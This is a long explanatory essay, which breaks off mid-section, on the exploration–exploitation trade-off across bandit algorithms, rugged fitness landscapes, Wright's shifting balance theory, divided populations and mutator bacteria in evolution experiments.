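# Exploration and exploitation in evolution, human culture and learning agents, and whether trained optimisers acquire exploration

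## What exploration costs and when it pays

Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present knowledge. Exploration means choosing an option for what it may reveal, even though another looks better now. A diner exploits by ordering the usual dish and explores by trying the new special. The same trade-off arises in evolving populations, where most new variants are no improvement but a few are useful; in human groups, which live by copying proven methods but need somebody to find new ones; and in computer programs that learn by trial and error.

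In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) described the trade-off in firms and other organisations. He counted search, variation, risk taking, experimentation and play as exploration, and refinement, efficiency, selection and execution as exploitation. An organisation that only explores uses resources on experiments but gains little from them, because it never develops any idea far enough. If it only exploits, it settles into a stable routine that may be much worse than others it could reach.

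March also argued that experience favours exploitation. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often benefit people far from those who did the exploring. Exploitation brings quick and clear feedback, so an organisation that learns from results gets better at exploiting faster than it gets better at exploring. Skill at the present method makes it more rewarding, which leads to more practice and more skill. A firm can become so good at an inferior technique that it gets better results from it than from a superior one at which it is still a beginner. March concluded that adaptive processes tend to work in the short run but undermine themselves in the long run.

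This is an argument about direction. To say how much exploration is worth in a given case takes a model with numbers in it.

### The bandit problem

The usual model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the basic version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a player has K arms and T pulls. Each arm's rewards come from its own fixed distribution, which the player does not know. After each pull, the player sees only the chosen arm's reward. Medical trials were an early motivation, because a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never sees how that patient would have done on another.

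Exploration is a problem only because the learner sees just the results of the actions it takes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which agents are trained by trial, error and reward. An agent that can query a simulator about any action in any situation has no exploration problem, whereas one whose only data come from its own actions faces the problem at every step.

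T, the number of choices still to come, is the horizon. The standard measure of failure is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start:

regret after T pulls = T × (mean reward of the best arm) − (sum of the mean rewards of the arms pulled)

The value of exploring depends on the horizon, as a simple example shows. A player can choose between two arms. The familiar arm yields an average of 0.6 per pull. The new arm yields 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and the player knows only that p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Given what the player knows, the new arm's expected yield is 0.5 per pull, so the first pull on it gives up 0.1 in expected immediate reward.

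Suppose the player tests the new arm once, keeps it for good after a success, and otherwise returns to the familiar arm. The test succeeds half the time. A success is evidence that p is high, and by Bayes' rule it raises the new arm's expected payment from 1/2 to 2/3. A failure lowers it to 1/3, but the player then returns to the familiar arm and its average payment of 0.6. Each later pull is therefore worth ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633 on average, and the expected total over T pulls is 0.5 + 0.633(T − 1). A player who never tests expects 0.6T.

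| Pulls (T) | Never test | Test once | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.03 | +0.03 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.20 | +0.20 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 63.20 | +3.20 |

The new arm is the same in every row of the table, but testing it breaks even at four pulls and is worthwhile from five. Testing loses a fixed 0.1 immediately and gains about 0.033 for each pull that remains afterwards. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. It shrinks as the horizon shortens and is zero on the last pull, when there is no later choice for the information to improve.

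This rule is crude, and a better one makes testing worthwhile on shorter runs. A player who keeps watching the new arm, and drops it if a failure follows the first success, expects 2.43 from four pulls, which is already enough to justify the test. On longer runs, regret measures how far a rule falls short of a player who knew p in advance. That player would always pick the better arm and average 0.68 per pull, or 68 over a hundred pulls. Over those hundred pulls, never testing has a regret of 8 and testing once has a regret of 4.8.

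An agent seldom knows exactly how many choices it has left. Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, note that discounting future rewards at a constant rate is equivalent to valuing them fully but facing a constant chance, after each choice, that the game ends. Impatience and the risk of interruption therefore discourage exploration in the same way. A changing world has a similar effect, because information that soon goes out of date can improve only a few choices. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, modelled an agent moving through a series of related environments. It did best by moving on early at first, while each new environment still taught it something about all the later ones, and by staying longer as its knowledge grew and its remaining steps ran down.

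### Three standard rules and their weaknesses

With two arms and a few pulls, a player can work out the best plan by hand. With many arms and thousands of pulls, this becomes laborious or impossible, so people use rules of thumb. The most obvious rule, always pulling the arm with the best record so far, can fail badly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that pay off with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst arm happens to succeed on its first two trials, its estimate rises above the starting estimate of 0.5 for the other two, and the player keeps pulling it. Its estimate then settles near 0.7 while the others stay at 0.5, so the player never tries the other arms or finds out that they are better.

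Epsilon-greedy repairs this by adding random trials:

with probability 1 − ε, pull the arm with the highest average so far; with probability ε, pull an arm at random

Epsilon-greedy's weakness is that its random trials ignore what the player has already learned. In another example from Russo and colleagues, a player has tried arm A a thousand times with 600 successes, arm B a thousand times with 400, and arm C five times with 2. B is almost certainly worse than A, while C could still be better. Epsilon-greedy experiments with B and C equally often, so the trials on B are wasted. A constant ε also loses reward indefinitely. Slivkins shows that even if ε shrinks at a well-chosen rate, the guaranteed limit on regret over T pulls grows in proportion to T^(2/3), whereas rules that adapt to results achieve roughly the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, those limits are 10,000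 and 1,000 for a million pulls.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adapts by treating each arm as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. After trying every arm once, the player always pulls the arm with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty about an arm, and it shrinks as that arm is tried more often. An arm can score high because its average reward is high or because it has rarely been tried, and either is a reason to pull it. With a horizon of 10,000 pulls, the scores of A, B and C are about 0.74, 0.54 and 2.3, so the player pulls C and leaves B alone.

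The bonus is too large. C's score is far above 1, the highest possible reward, and if C kept succeeding 40 per cent of the time, the player would pull it some 160 times before its score fell below A's. Russo and colleagues measured the effect of the bonus's size in a simulated website that recommends ten items out of fifty. UCB's regret was 711 with the full bonus and 160 with a tenth of it. The researchers found the smaller bonus by trying a range of values on the same problem they were measuring, which a player facing a new problem cannot do.

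Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses randomness but aims it. The player keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. For arms that either succeed or fail, starting from complete ignorance, the distribution after s successes and f failures is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

which has mean (1 + s)/(2 + s + f) and narrows as trials accumulate. Before each pull the player draws one value at random from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm whose draw is highest. Each arm thus gets chosen with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. For A, B and C those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. In the website simulation Thompson sampling had a regret of 183 with no tuning. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) puts its guaranteed regret at the same rate as UCB's, of order √(KT log T), which is close to the best that any rule can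 achieve.

But the Thompson rule does not depend on T. In the two-arm example above, a Thompson player still picks the untested arm 40 per cent of the time on the last pull, at an expected loss of 0.1, even though no later pull can use the information. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) lists short horizons with many arms among the settings where the method does poorly, and reports a general view that it explores too much even in milder settings. To address this, Russo, Tse and Van Roy propose a satisficing version that looks for an arm that is good enough.

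Thompson sampling also misses information that comes from an inferior option. Suppose exactly one of many arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. An extra arm gives a reward of at most a half, and the size of that reward reveals which arm is the winner. One pull of the extra arm would therefore be enough, but Thompson sampling never pulls it because it cannot be the best arm. Instead, it tries the others one at a time.

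The Gittins index gives an exact solution to the bandit problem when the arms are independent, the player has a prior belief about each, and future rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain that the player finds the value of a sure alternative that would be just as attractive as each uncertain arm, then always pulls the arm with the highest value.

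### Rugged landscapes

In a bandit problem, the learner can choose any arm but doesn't know how much reward each one gives. In evolution and invention, the difficulty is often that there are too many possible designs to list, and a searcher reaches new ones by altering the one it has. Biologists picture this as a landscape in which each design is a location, similar designs are neighbours, and height represents quality or, in evolution, fitness. A local optimum is a design that is better than all its near neighbours but not the best overall, and a landscape with many local optima is called rugged.

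The simplest way to search such a landscape is hill climbing, which moves to a better neighbouring design until there is none. This is pure exploitation, and it can fail even when a design has only two parts. Suppose each part can be in state 0 or 1, and 00 scores 0.7, 01 scores 0.4, 10 scores 0.3 and 11 scores 0.9. A hill climber at 00 can change only one part at a time. Either change lowers the score, so it stays at 00 and never reaches 11.

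Biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model generates landscapes of this kind with adjustable ruggedness. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) describes how it builds them. A design has N parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The model sets this contribution by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of those K + 1 states. The fitness of the design is the average of its N contributions.

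When K is 0, each part's best state doesn't depend on the other parts, so the landscape has a single peak. A hill climber reaches it from anywhere, after about N/2 steps from a random start. When K is N − 1, its maximum, changing any part randomly redraws every part's contribution to fitness, so neighbouring designs have unrelated fitness. A design then has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being fitter than all N of its neighbours. With ten parts, about 93 of the 1,024 designs are local optima. Climbs are also short, because each step upward roughly halves the number of fitter designs still available, as the review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains. The length of a climb therefore grows only with the logarithm of N.

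Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, found that the distribution of local optima depends strongly on which parts interact with which, as well as on K. Besides getting stuck at a local optimum, a search can take a very long time to reach one. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) proves that on some landscapes with K as low as 2, a search that accepts only fitter single changes needs exponentially many steps to reach any local optimum.

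To escape a low peak, a searcher has to make a move that looks wrong locally, such as accepting a worse design for a while, making several changes at once or starting again elsewhere. Each gives up something now for a chance of something better later, so it is exploration in the same sense as pulling an unknown arm in a bandit problem. Populations have other ways to cross the low ground between peaks as well.

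### Exploration that nobody chooses

A population can explore even if none of its members weighs the downsides of exploring against the benefits. Mutation produces variants regardless of what could be learned from them, and most are no better than their parents, but the lineage still samples new designs.

March built a model in which an organisation does this. The world has 30 features, each either +1 or −1. Fifty members start with random beliefs about these features, and the organisation starts with a blank official code of beliefs. Members' beliefs gradually shift towards the code, and the code gradually shifts towards the beliefs of the members who are currently right about more features than it is. Nobody runs an experiment or observes the world directly.

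In March's simulations, organisations ended up with more accurate beliefs when their members were slow to adopt the code, the organisation's shared set of beliefs. Fast learners soon agreed with the code, including its mistakes, which left no differing beliefs to correct it with. Slow learners kept their own beliefs long enough for the correct ones to be added to the code. For any given average learning speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group. Before beliefs settled, slow learners supplied most of the improvement and fast learners got most of the benefit, so no member had an obvious reason to learn slowly.

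Staff turnover had a similar effect. New recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew overlapped less with the code. When March let features of the world change at random, the code of an organisation with fixed membership improved for a time, then got worse until it was no better than guesswork. An organisation that replaced a tenth of its members each period kept a moderate level of knowledge.

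The two-arm example shows why individual and group interests can conflict. Suppose five people each pull once, in turn, while the others watch. Each person has a horizon of one, so each does best by taking the familiar arm if nobody has tried the new one. The group has a horizon of five, so it gains if the first person tests the new arm. That person expects to lose 0.1, and the other four share the benefit. If its members choose freely, a group may therefore explore too little. It may also explore well because of slowness, ignorance or chance differences that no member would choose.

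### Four ways an agent could come to explore

When a single agent explores, we cannot tell why from its behaviour alone. Its exploration could have at least four origins, and each would lead us to expect different behaviour in new circumstances.

A designer can build exploration into an agent by giving it a rule such as epsilon-greedy, UCB or Thompson sampling. The agent then follows the rule whether or not exploring helps in a particular case.

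Training can reinforce exploration when it leads to higher total reward. Suppose a training process scores an agent on its total reward across many two-arm games like the one above and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the games last a hundred pulls, testing the new arm raises the score, so training strengthens it, but if they last only two pulls, training eliminates it. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents with memory on many related tasks, relies on this effect, so nobody has to specify a rule for exploring.

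An agent trained to reproduce the recorded choices of people or programs that experiment will reproduce some of their experimenting, but it may not learn what made those choices sensible. For instance, it may copy how often they tried something new but not how they took account of the time remaining.

Finally, an agent can come to value novelty or information itself. *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2019) argues for treating this as a separate goal. It points out that animals explore when no reward is in prospect and sometimes give up reward to learn something. In the proposed scheme, learning and collecting reward compete for control of behaviour. The agent acts to learn whenever the value of what it learned from its last observation exceeds the value of its last reward by some margin, and otherwise acts to collect reward. The rule is simple, but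 it needs a common scale for comparing information with reward, and the choice of scale determines how much reward the agent will give up.

The last pull of a game separates some of these cases. An agent that has correctly learned to explore only as a means to reward takes the familiar arm, because new information can no longer help it. An agent that values novelty at more than 0.1 still takes the new arm. An agent running Thompson sampling sometimes does too, and an imitator may, so choosing the new arm on the last pull is not enough to show that an agent values novelty for its own sake.

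## How divided populations search in parallel

Biologists call the low ground between two peaks a fitness valley. In the simplest kind, which stopped the hill climber with the two-part design, two mutations each reduce fitness on their own but raise it together. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* lists cancers, microbes and pandemic waves among the cases where such pairs occur. Selection tends to remove organisms that carry only one of the two mutations, so it isn't obvious how any organism comes to carry both.

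### Two routes across a valley

*Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2013) models a fitness valley with three genotypes in asexual organisms such as bacteria, which inherit all their genes from one parent. The original genotype has fitness 1. A harmful mutation lowers fitness to 1 − δ, and a second, beneficial mutation raises it to 1 + s.

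One way to cross the valley is sequential fixation. A mutation is fixed when every member of the population carries it. Luck partly determines which organisms reproduce and which die, so a mutation's frequency changes at random from one generation to the next. This random change, called genetic drift, can fix even a harmful mutation in a small population. The whole population is then at the bottom of the valley, where the beneficial mutation can arise in any member and spread by ordinary selection.

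In a population of N, the chance that a single new harmful mutant's descendants take over is

(e^δ − 1) / (e^(Nδ) − 1)

A mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N individuals. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent has a 0.58 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100, not far below the 1 per cent chance of a neutral mutation. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about 1 in 2.2 million. The larger population produces ten times as many mutants, but it still takes about 1,300 times as long for one of them to take over.

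The other route is tunnelling, in which the harmful mutation stays rare. Before its carriers die out, one of their descendants also acquires the beneficial mutation. The double mutant then takes over, without the population as a whole going through the low point in fitness.

A rough calculation gives the odds. A line of harmful mutants produces about 1/δ births before it dies out. Each birth has a small chance μ of adding the beneficial mutation, and a new double mutant has a chance of about s of taking over. For a fairly deep valley, this gives

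chance that a harmful mutant leads to a successful double mutant ≈ μs/δ

If μ is one in a million and both δ and s are 1 per cent, the chance is one in a million. This chance doesn't depend on population size, whereas the chance of fixing the harmful mutation falls steeply as the population grows. In this example, tunnelling becomes more likely than sequential fixation above about 920 individuals. Tunnelling also gets faster as a population grows, because twice as many organisms produce twice as many harmful mutants.

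### Wright's shifting balance theory

In *With a little help from my friends*, Obolski, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2017) point out that the two stages of crossing a fitness valley need opposite conditions. Weak selection lets harmful mutants survive long enough to produce the better genotype, but strong selection helps that genotype spread.

In the early 1930s, the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed that a species could meet both needs if it was divided into small, partly isolated groups, or demes. He wrote that a species must have "some trial and error mechanism on a grand scale" to find its way from lower to higher peaks. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, describe three phases in his theory. First, drift carries a deme down into a valley. Selection then takes the deme up a new peak. Finally, demes on higher peaks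 send out more migrants than the others, which spreads their genotype through the species. Wright thought that most adaptation in sexual species happened this way. Ronald Fisher is associated with the rival view that selection among individuals in a large population is enough.

Coyne and colleagues accepted that the first two phases can happen, but only under restricted conditions. The rate at which drift carries a deme across a valley falls exponentially with the product of the deme's size and the strength of selection against the intermediates. Crossings are extremely rare once that product is above 10.

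They also argued that drift is often unnecessary. Suppose a bird species feeds on small and large seeds, and large seeds are more plentiful. A bird with a medium-sized bill handles both badly, so a fitness valley separates small bills from large ones. But a population whose average bill is medium-sized also contains birds with small and large bills that feed well. Its average fitness need not fall, and selection alone may take it to large bills. A change in the environment can also remove a valley temporarily, and many peaks may be connected by ridges along which fitness does not fall.

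They objected mainly to the third phase. A mutation that is beneficial on its own can spread from a few copies, but a combination of genes that needed drift to become established is often at a disadvantage where it is rare, because its carriers mate with the local majority and their offspring inherit only part of the combination. Slight differences in population density can stop it spreading. A fitter deme also doesn't necessarily grow larger or send out more migrants, although Wright had assumed it would. The critics found almost no observations that Wright's theory explained better than ordinary selection did. Breeding experiments had also failed to show that selection works better in divided populations than in large undivided ones.

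Two groups replied in 1998 that the critics had dismissed the theory too soon. Coyne, Barton and Turelli summarise and answer both replies in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?* (2000). Peck and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that the third phase may work more often than the critics thought. Wade and Goodnight pointed out that most species are subdivided, that a gene's effect depends on the other genes around it, and that selection between groups can change laboratory populations. They added that drift can increase the genetic variation in a deme, which makes a valley shallower or removes it.

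The critics answered that evidence for each part of the theory does not show that the parts work together. They also disputed some of the experiments, including a study of hens that Wade and Goodnight had cited as a case where selection between groups succeeded after selection of individuals had failed. The breeder kept sisters together in cages of nine and bred from the most productive cages. Egg production rose, mainly because the hens injured each other less. But nobody in that study had tried selecting individual hens, so it could not show which method worked better.

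This criticism weakens Wright's claim that most adaptation happens this way more than it weakens the idea that dividing a population sometimes helps. Obolski and colleagues note that the theory works in specific cases, but that biologists still disagree about how many realistic cases it covers.

### How much division can speed up a crossing

Bitbol and Schwab tested a narrower claim, without Wright's assumption about migrants. In their model, all demes are the same size and exchange individuals at a fixed rate, regardless of fitness. Because the organisms are asexual, mating can't break up a successful combination of mutations. A migrant with both mutations is fitter than the original residents wherever it arrives.

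Suppose a single deme takes 100,000 generations on average to cross a valley, and spends almost all of them waiting for the harmful mutation to become fixed. Its chance of crossing is then about 1 in 100,000 per generation. With ten isolated demes, the chance that at least one crosses is about 1 in 10,000 per generation, so the fastest takes 10,000 generations on average. In general, the fastest of D isolated demes crosses D times sooner than an average one.

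Ten demes contain ten times as many organisms as one, so testing whether division helps requires comparing them with an undivided population of the same total size. If single demes cross by tunnelling, the undivided population also takes 10,000 generations, because it produces mutants ten times as fast as one deme. Division then doesn't make the crossing faster, and the better genotype still has to spread from deme to deme.

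The result is different if single demes cross by sequential fixation. If the first mutation is neutral and the undivided population also crosses this way, it produces ten times as many mutants as one deme, but each is only a tenth as likely to take over. It therefore takes 100,000 generations, ten times as long as the fastest deme. If the first mutation is harmful, the undivided population is at an even greater disadvantage, until tunnelling becomes its quicker route.

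The gain also depends on migration. Without migration, each deme must cross the fitness valley on its own, and in this example the slowest takes about 293,000 generations on average. If migration is too frequent, newcomers with the original genotype displace the harmful mutation before the beneficial one arises, and the population behaves as if it were undivided. The best rate is low enough for demes to search separately but high enough for a successful genotype to spread quickly.

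Bitbol and Schwab checked this by simulating seven demes. An isolated deme took 3.28 million units of time to cross, and an undivided population of the same total size took 1.74 million. At the best migration rate, the divided population took 0.50 million. That is 6.5 times as fast as an isolated deme, close to the maximum of seven, and 3.5 times as fast as the undivided population. The highest suitable migration rate was 359 times the lowest. Dividing a population into more demes makes crossing at the best migration rate faster, but it narrows the range of suitable rates because a success has to spread to more demes.

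The figures for real bacteria are less encouraging. For *E. coli*, Bitbol and Schwab considered 100 demes of 50,000 cells each and a double mutant with a 1 per cent advantage. Splitting the population this way would make the crossing 18 times faster if the first mutation were neutral, and about 270 times faster in the best case, where the first mutation lowers fitness by only 0.003 per cent. If it lowered fitness by more than 0.022 per cent, the demes would tunnel and splitting the population would give no significant speedup. Even with a neutral first mutation, the crossing would take 130 million generations, compared with 2.4 billion in an undivided population. That is far too long to observe in a laboratory, although a landscape with many valleys might have one that the population crosses sooner.

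### Small populations take different uphill paths

Division can also help when there is no valley to cross. In a large population, nearly every possible beneficial mutation occurs, and the one with the largest immediate benefit usually displaces the others. Large populations therefore tend to climb the same steep slope, even if it leads to a low peak. A small population often lacks that mutation and fixes a less beneficial one, which may put it on a path to a higher peak.

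Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, looked for this effect in *E. coli*. In each of two growth media, they compared 24 small populations (about 500,000 cells each) with 6 large ones (about 25 million each) after 500 generations. They expected the simple medium, which had glucose as its only carbon source, to give a fairly smooth landscape, and the complex medium, a broth with many nutrients, to give a more rugged one. They measured fitness by growing the evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestor.

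In the simple medium, the large populations improved more. In the complex medium, the small populations were fitter on average and differed more from each other. The researchers followed 12 of the small populations, and three ended up fitter than the best large population. After 100 generations, these three had improved less than the other nine, as expected if they had started up a gentler slope that led to a higher peak. The researchers picked out these three after seeing the results, so their results are weaker evidence than the difference in averages.

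Rozen and colleagues could not measure how rugged either landscape was, and they acknowledged that some populations may have specialised in different nutrients. The small populations also had no migration between them, so the experiment tested the effect of population size, not the effect of dividing a population into connected groups.

Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated evolution on landscapes whose ruggedness they could set. They ran populations starting from 100, 10,000 and 1 million cells 100 times on each of 50 rugged landscapes. The medium-sized population ended up fitter than the large one in an average of 22 per cent of runs, ranging from 2 to 54 per cent across landscapes. The smallest population beat the largest in only 0.3 per cent of runs and was still gaining fitness when the simulations ended, with about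 29 beneficial mutations still available. On nearly smooth landscapes, the medium-sized population lost its advantage.

A single medium-sized population thus usually does worse than a large one. But a million cells could form a hundred such populations. If each had only a 2 per cent chance of beating the large population, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 87 per cent of the time. Migrants could then carry its genotype to the others.

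The best population size also depends on how long a population has to adapt. In *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, Servajean and Bitbol (2023) studied populations in which mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arises. In the long run, average fitness rose steadily with population size. But on landscapes with few peaks, the first peak a population reached from a random start was often highest at an intermediate size. Very large populations may take extremely long to gain their long-run advantage because they rarely cross the valleys between peaks.

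Coyne and colleagues compare drift to a computer search method called simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design. In their version, the chance of accepting one is

(new fitness / old fitness)^(2N)

where N plays the part of deme size. If a change lowers fitness by 1 per cent, the chance of accepting it is 82 per cent when N is 10 and about 2 in a billion when N is 1,000. The method starts with a low N, which makes the search almost random, and raises it slowly so that the search settles on a high peak. The critics add that real populations don't shrink and slowly regrow each time they adapt.

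### When division slows adaptation

Experiments that do vary migration have had mixed results, as Bitbol and Schwab note. In one of the largest tests of division, researchers evolved 976 asexual populations of budding yeast with several degrees of subdivision. Division slowed adaptation, and on average even the luckiest demes in the divided populations found no fitter genotypes than the well-mixed populations did. When beneficial mutations are easy to find, a population gains more from spreading them quickly than from searching more widely.

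Division did help in a more recent study, on a landscape built from laboratory measurements. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025) made all 1,024 combinations of mutations at ten sites in an antibody against the virus that causes Covid-19. They measured how stably each version folds and used this as its fitness, which gave a landscape with several local optima. They then simulated the evolution of well-mixed populations and of populations arranged in a ring, where a mutation could spread only a short distance in each generation.

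In the well-mixed populations, the most common successful routes to the best antibody avoided the local optima, and a population that settled on one usually stayed there. In the ring, the three most common successful routes all passed through the same local optimum and then left it. Variants spread slowly around the ring, so others survived long enough for a better combination to appear. The ring populations were also more likely to reach the best antibody first, when success was defined as that antibody reaching a moderate share of the population. On a smooth landscape, the ring only made success less likely.

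The effect depended on the shape of this landscape. On artificial NK landscapes with the same number of peaks, success was much rarer and the ring helped much less. The evolution was also simulated, and an antibody's fitness in a patient depends on more than how stably it folds.

### Search without a searcher

Divided populations explore through chance and isolation. As with the slow learners in March's organisation, differences last because they spread slowly. A bacterium with a harmful mutation leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours, but it isn't giving up descendants in order to learn anything.

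Distance and physical barriers divide populations of animals and plants, and HIV can form separate populations in the organs of a single patient. Such divisions can speed up the search, but they don't arise for that reason. Coyne and colleagues found that Wright's arguments for his shifting balance theory often sounded as if evolution had a purpose. They replied that even if the process he described were more efficient than ordinary selection, there would be no reason to expect evolution to work in the most efficient way.

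## How selection changes the supply of new variants

Selection can act on the processes that supply new variants, such as the copying and repair of DNA. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variants its evolvability. They disagree about whether natural selection can improve it, because selection favours organisms that do well now, while the benefits of better variants come later, if at all. Draghi and Wagner (2008) partly answer this objection by arguing that selection integrates information about past conditions, so it can appear to anticipate the future. This helps a lineage only if its future resembles its past.

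### How mutators spread and why they decline

A mutator is an organism with an unusually high mutation rate, typically because one of its DNA repair genes no longer works. Mutators often take over populations of bacteria and yeast. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* explains that biologists had instead expected selection to keep mutation rates as low as possible, because the vast majority of mutations with any visible effect are harmful.

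Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) shows how selection can change the supply of new variants. Since 1988, 12 populations of *E. coli* have been evolving asexually in identical conditions. By 50,000 generations, six had become hypermutable, with single-letter DNA changes typically about 100 times as frequent as in the original strain.

The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* explains this with a rough calculation. A cell of the original strain makes about 0.0005 single-letter mutations each time it copies its genome. Even in a mutator with 100 times that rate, about 95 per cent of offspring have no new mutation. Harmful mutations in the rest reduce the mutator's fitness by about 1 per cent, so selection removes mutators slowly. New ones keep appearing because damage to any of about a dozen large genes can produce one. At any time, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 cells are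 mutators.

Suppose the figure is 1 in 2,000. Each mutator is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that spreads through the population, so the mutators together have about a 5 per cent chance of producing it. If one does, its descendants replace all the other cells. They inherit the whole genome, including the broken repair gene, which spreads along with the beneficial mutation. Biologists call this hitchhiking. After 14 such takeovers,

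chance that a mutator produced at least one of the winners ≈ 1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51

Once mutators are common, normal cells rarely displace them. When mutators make up 1 per cent of the population, they are as likely to produce the next successful variant as all the normal cells combined. At 50 per cent, they are 100 times as likely to do so.

This advantage lasts only while large improvements remain available to the population. As they run out, the 1 per cent disadvantage matters more, and a mutation that lowers the mutation rate can spread. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss, Barrick and Tenaillon, 2013) reports that in one of Lenski's populations, one mutation raised the rate about 150-fold and later mutations in a second gene reduced it by 40 to 60 per cent. A partial reduction like this can be better than a full one. Halving a hundredfold rate removes half the disadvantage,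 but the cell still produces 50 times as many beneficial mutations as the original strain.

The rate of new mutations fell clearly in three of the six hypermutable populations, and in one of them it returned almost to its original level (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020, *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*). In that population, a repair gene contained a six-letter sequence three times in a row. A change in the number of copies disabled the gene, and a return to three copies restored it. Most mutations are hard to reverse, but this kind is easier because the enzymes that copy DNA often slip on repeated sequences and add or drop a copy.

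A fall in the mutation rate isn't always due to selection for a lower rate. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator* followed *E. coli* that lacked part of a repair gene for 1,500 generations and consistently found descendants with mutation rates more than 35 times lower. The researchers suggest that these descendants spread because of other improvements, such as producing fewer DNA-damaging chemicals.

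The spread of a mutator also doesn't mean that a higher mutation rate is good for the population. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment*, hypermutable populations accumulated more genetic changes, but the results did not support the idea that a higher mutation rate speeds up adaptation. Many of the extra changes had spread only because they were in the same genomes as beneficial ones.

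Mutators also arise outside laboratory flasks. In *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020) found that some *E. coli* in the guts of mice mutated at up to 1,000 times the normal rate. Lineages with very different mutation rates coexisted in the gut for more than 1,000 generations.

### Recombination

Organisms that reproduce sexually have a second source of variants. Recombination puts genes from two parents into new combinations, so a beneficial mutation can spread without the rest of the genome in which it arose. This makes hitchhiking harder. Recombination can separate a mutator gene from the beneficial mutation it produced, and mutators do best in populations with little recombination (Wagner, 2022).

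In an experiment with budding yeast, researchers evolved 6 sexual and 12 asexual populations for about 1,000 generations. Each had an effective size of around 100,000, and the sexual populations mated every 90 generations. The sexual populations gained significantly more fitness than the asexual ones.

The researchers sequenced four populations of each kind as they evolved and found an average of 44 new mutations per population. In the asexual populations, groups of unrelated mutations rose and fell in frequency together because they were in the same lineage. Some beneficial mutations disappeared when a competing lineage won, and some harmful ones became fixed because the winning lineage carried them. In the sexual populations, mutations mostly spread or disappeared independently. Fewer became fixed, and the researchers found no harmful ones among them.

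Recombination thus brings together beneficial mutations that would otherwise compete, and separates them from harmful ones. But a sexual parent passes on only half its genes, and mating can break up combinations that work well. The researchers made the yeast mate on a fixed schedule, so their experiment shows that sex can speed up adaptation but not that it evolved for this reason.

### Bacteria that had to keep switching

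A mutator produces more of every kind of mutation, most of them useless or harmful. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, asked whether selection could instead make useful mutations more likely than others. They used two forms of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One overproduces cellulose and forms a mat at the surface of the liquid it grows in. The other makes no cellulose and lives in these mats. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The mat is a good habitat for the second form, which uses up the oxygen in the liquid and so favours bacteria that can form a mat at the surface.

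The researchers started a tube from one mat-forming colony, waited six days and searched a sample for the other form. They used a single colony of that form to start a new tube, waited three days and searched for mat-formers. Because each tube started from a single colony, each switch between forms required a new mutation.

The researchers ran four metapopulations of eight lineages each. When a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, they discarded it and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen successful lineage. Selection therefore acted both within tubes, where it favoured cells that grew well, and between tubes, where it favoured lineages that could keep changing form.

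In two metapopulations, lineages with broken DNA repair genes took over, and the genome-wide mutation rate rose 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. A third suffered a mass extinction at its 48th switch. The fourth completed 80 switches with no rise in its overall mutation rate, and the researchers sequenced its bacteria to find out why.

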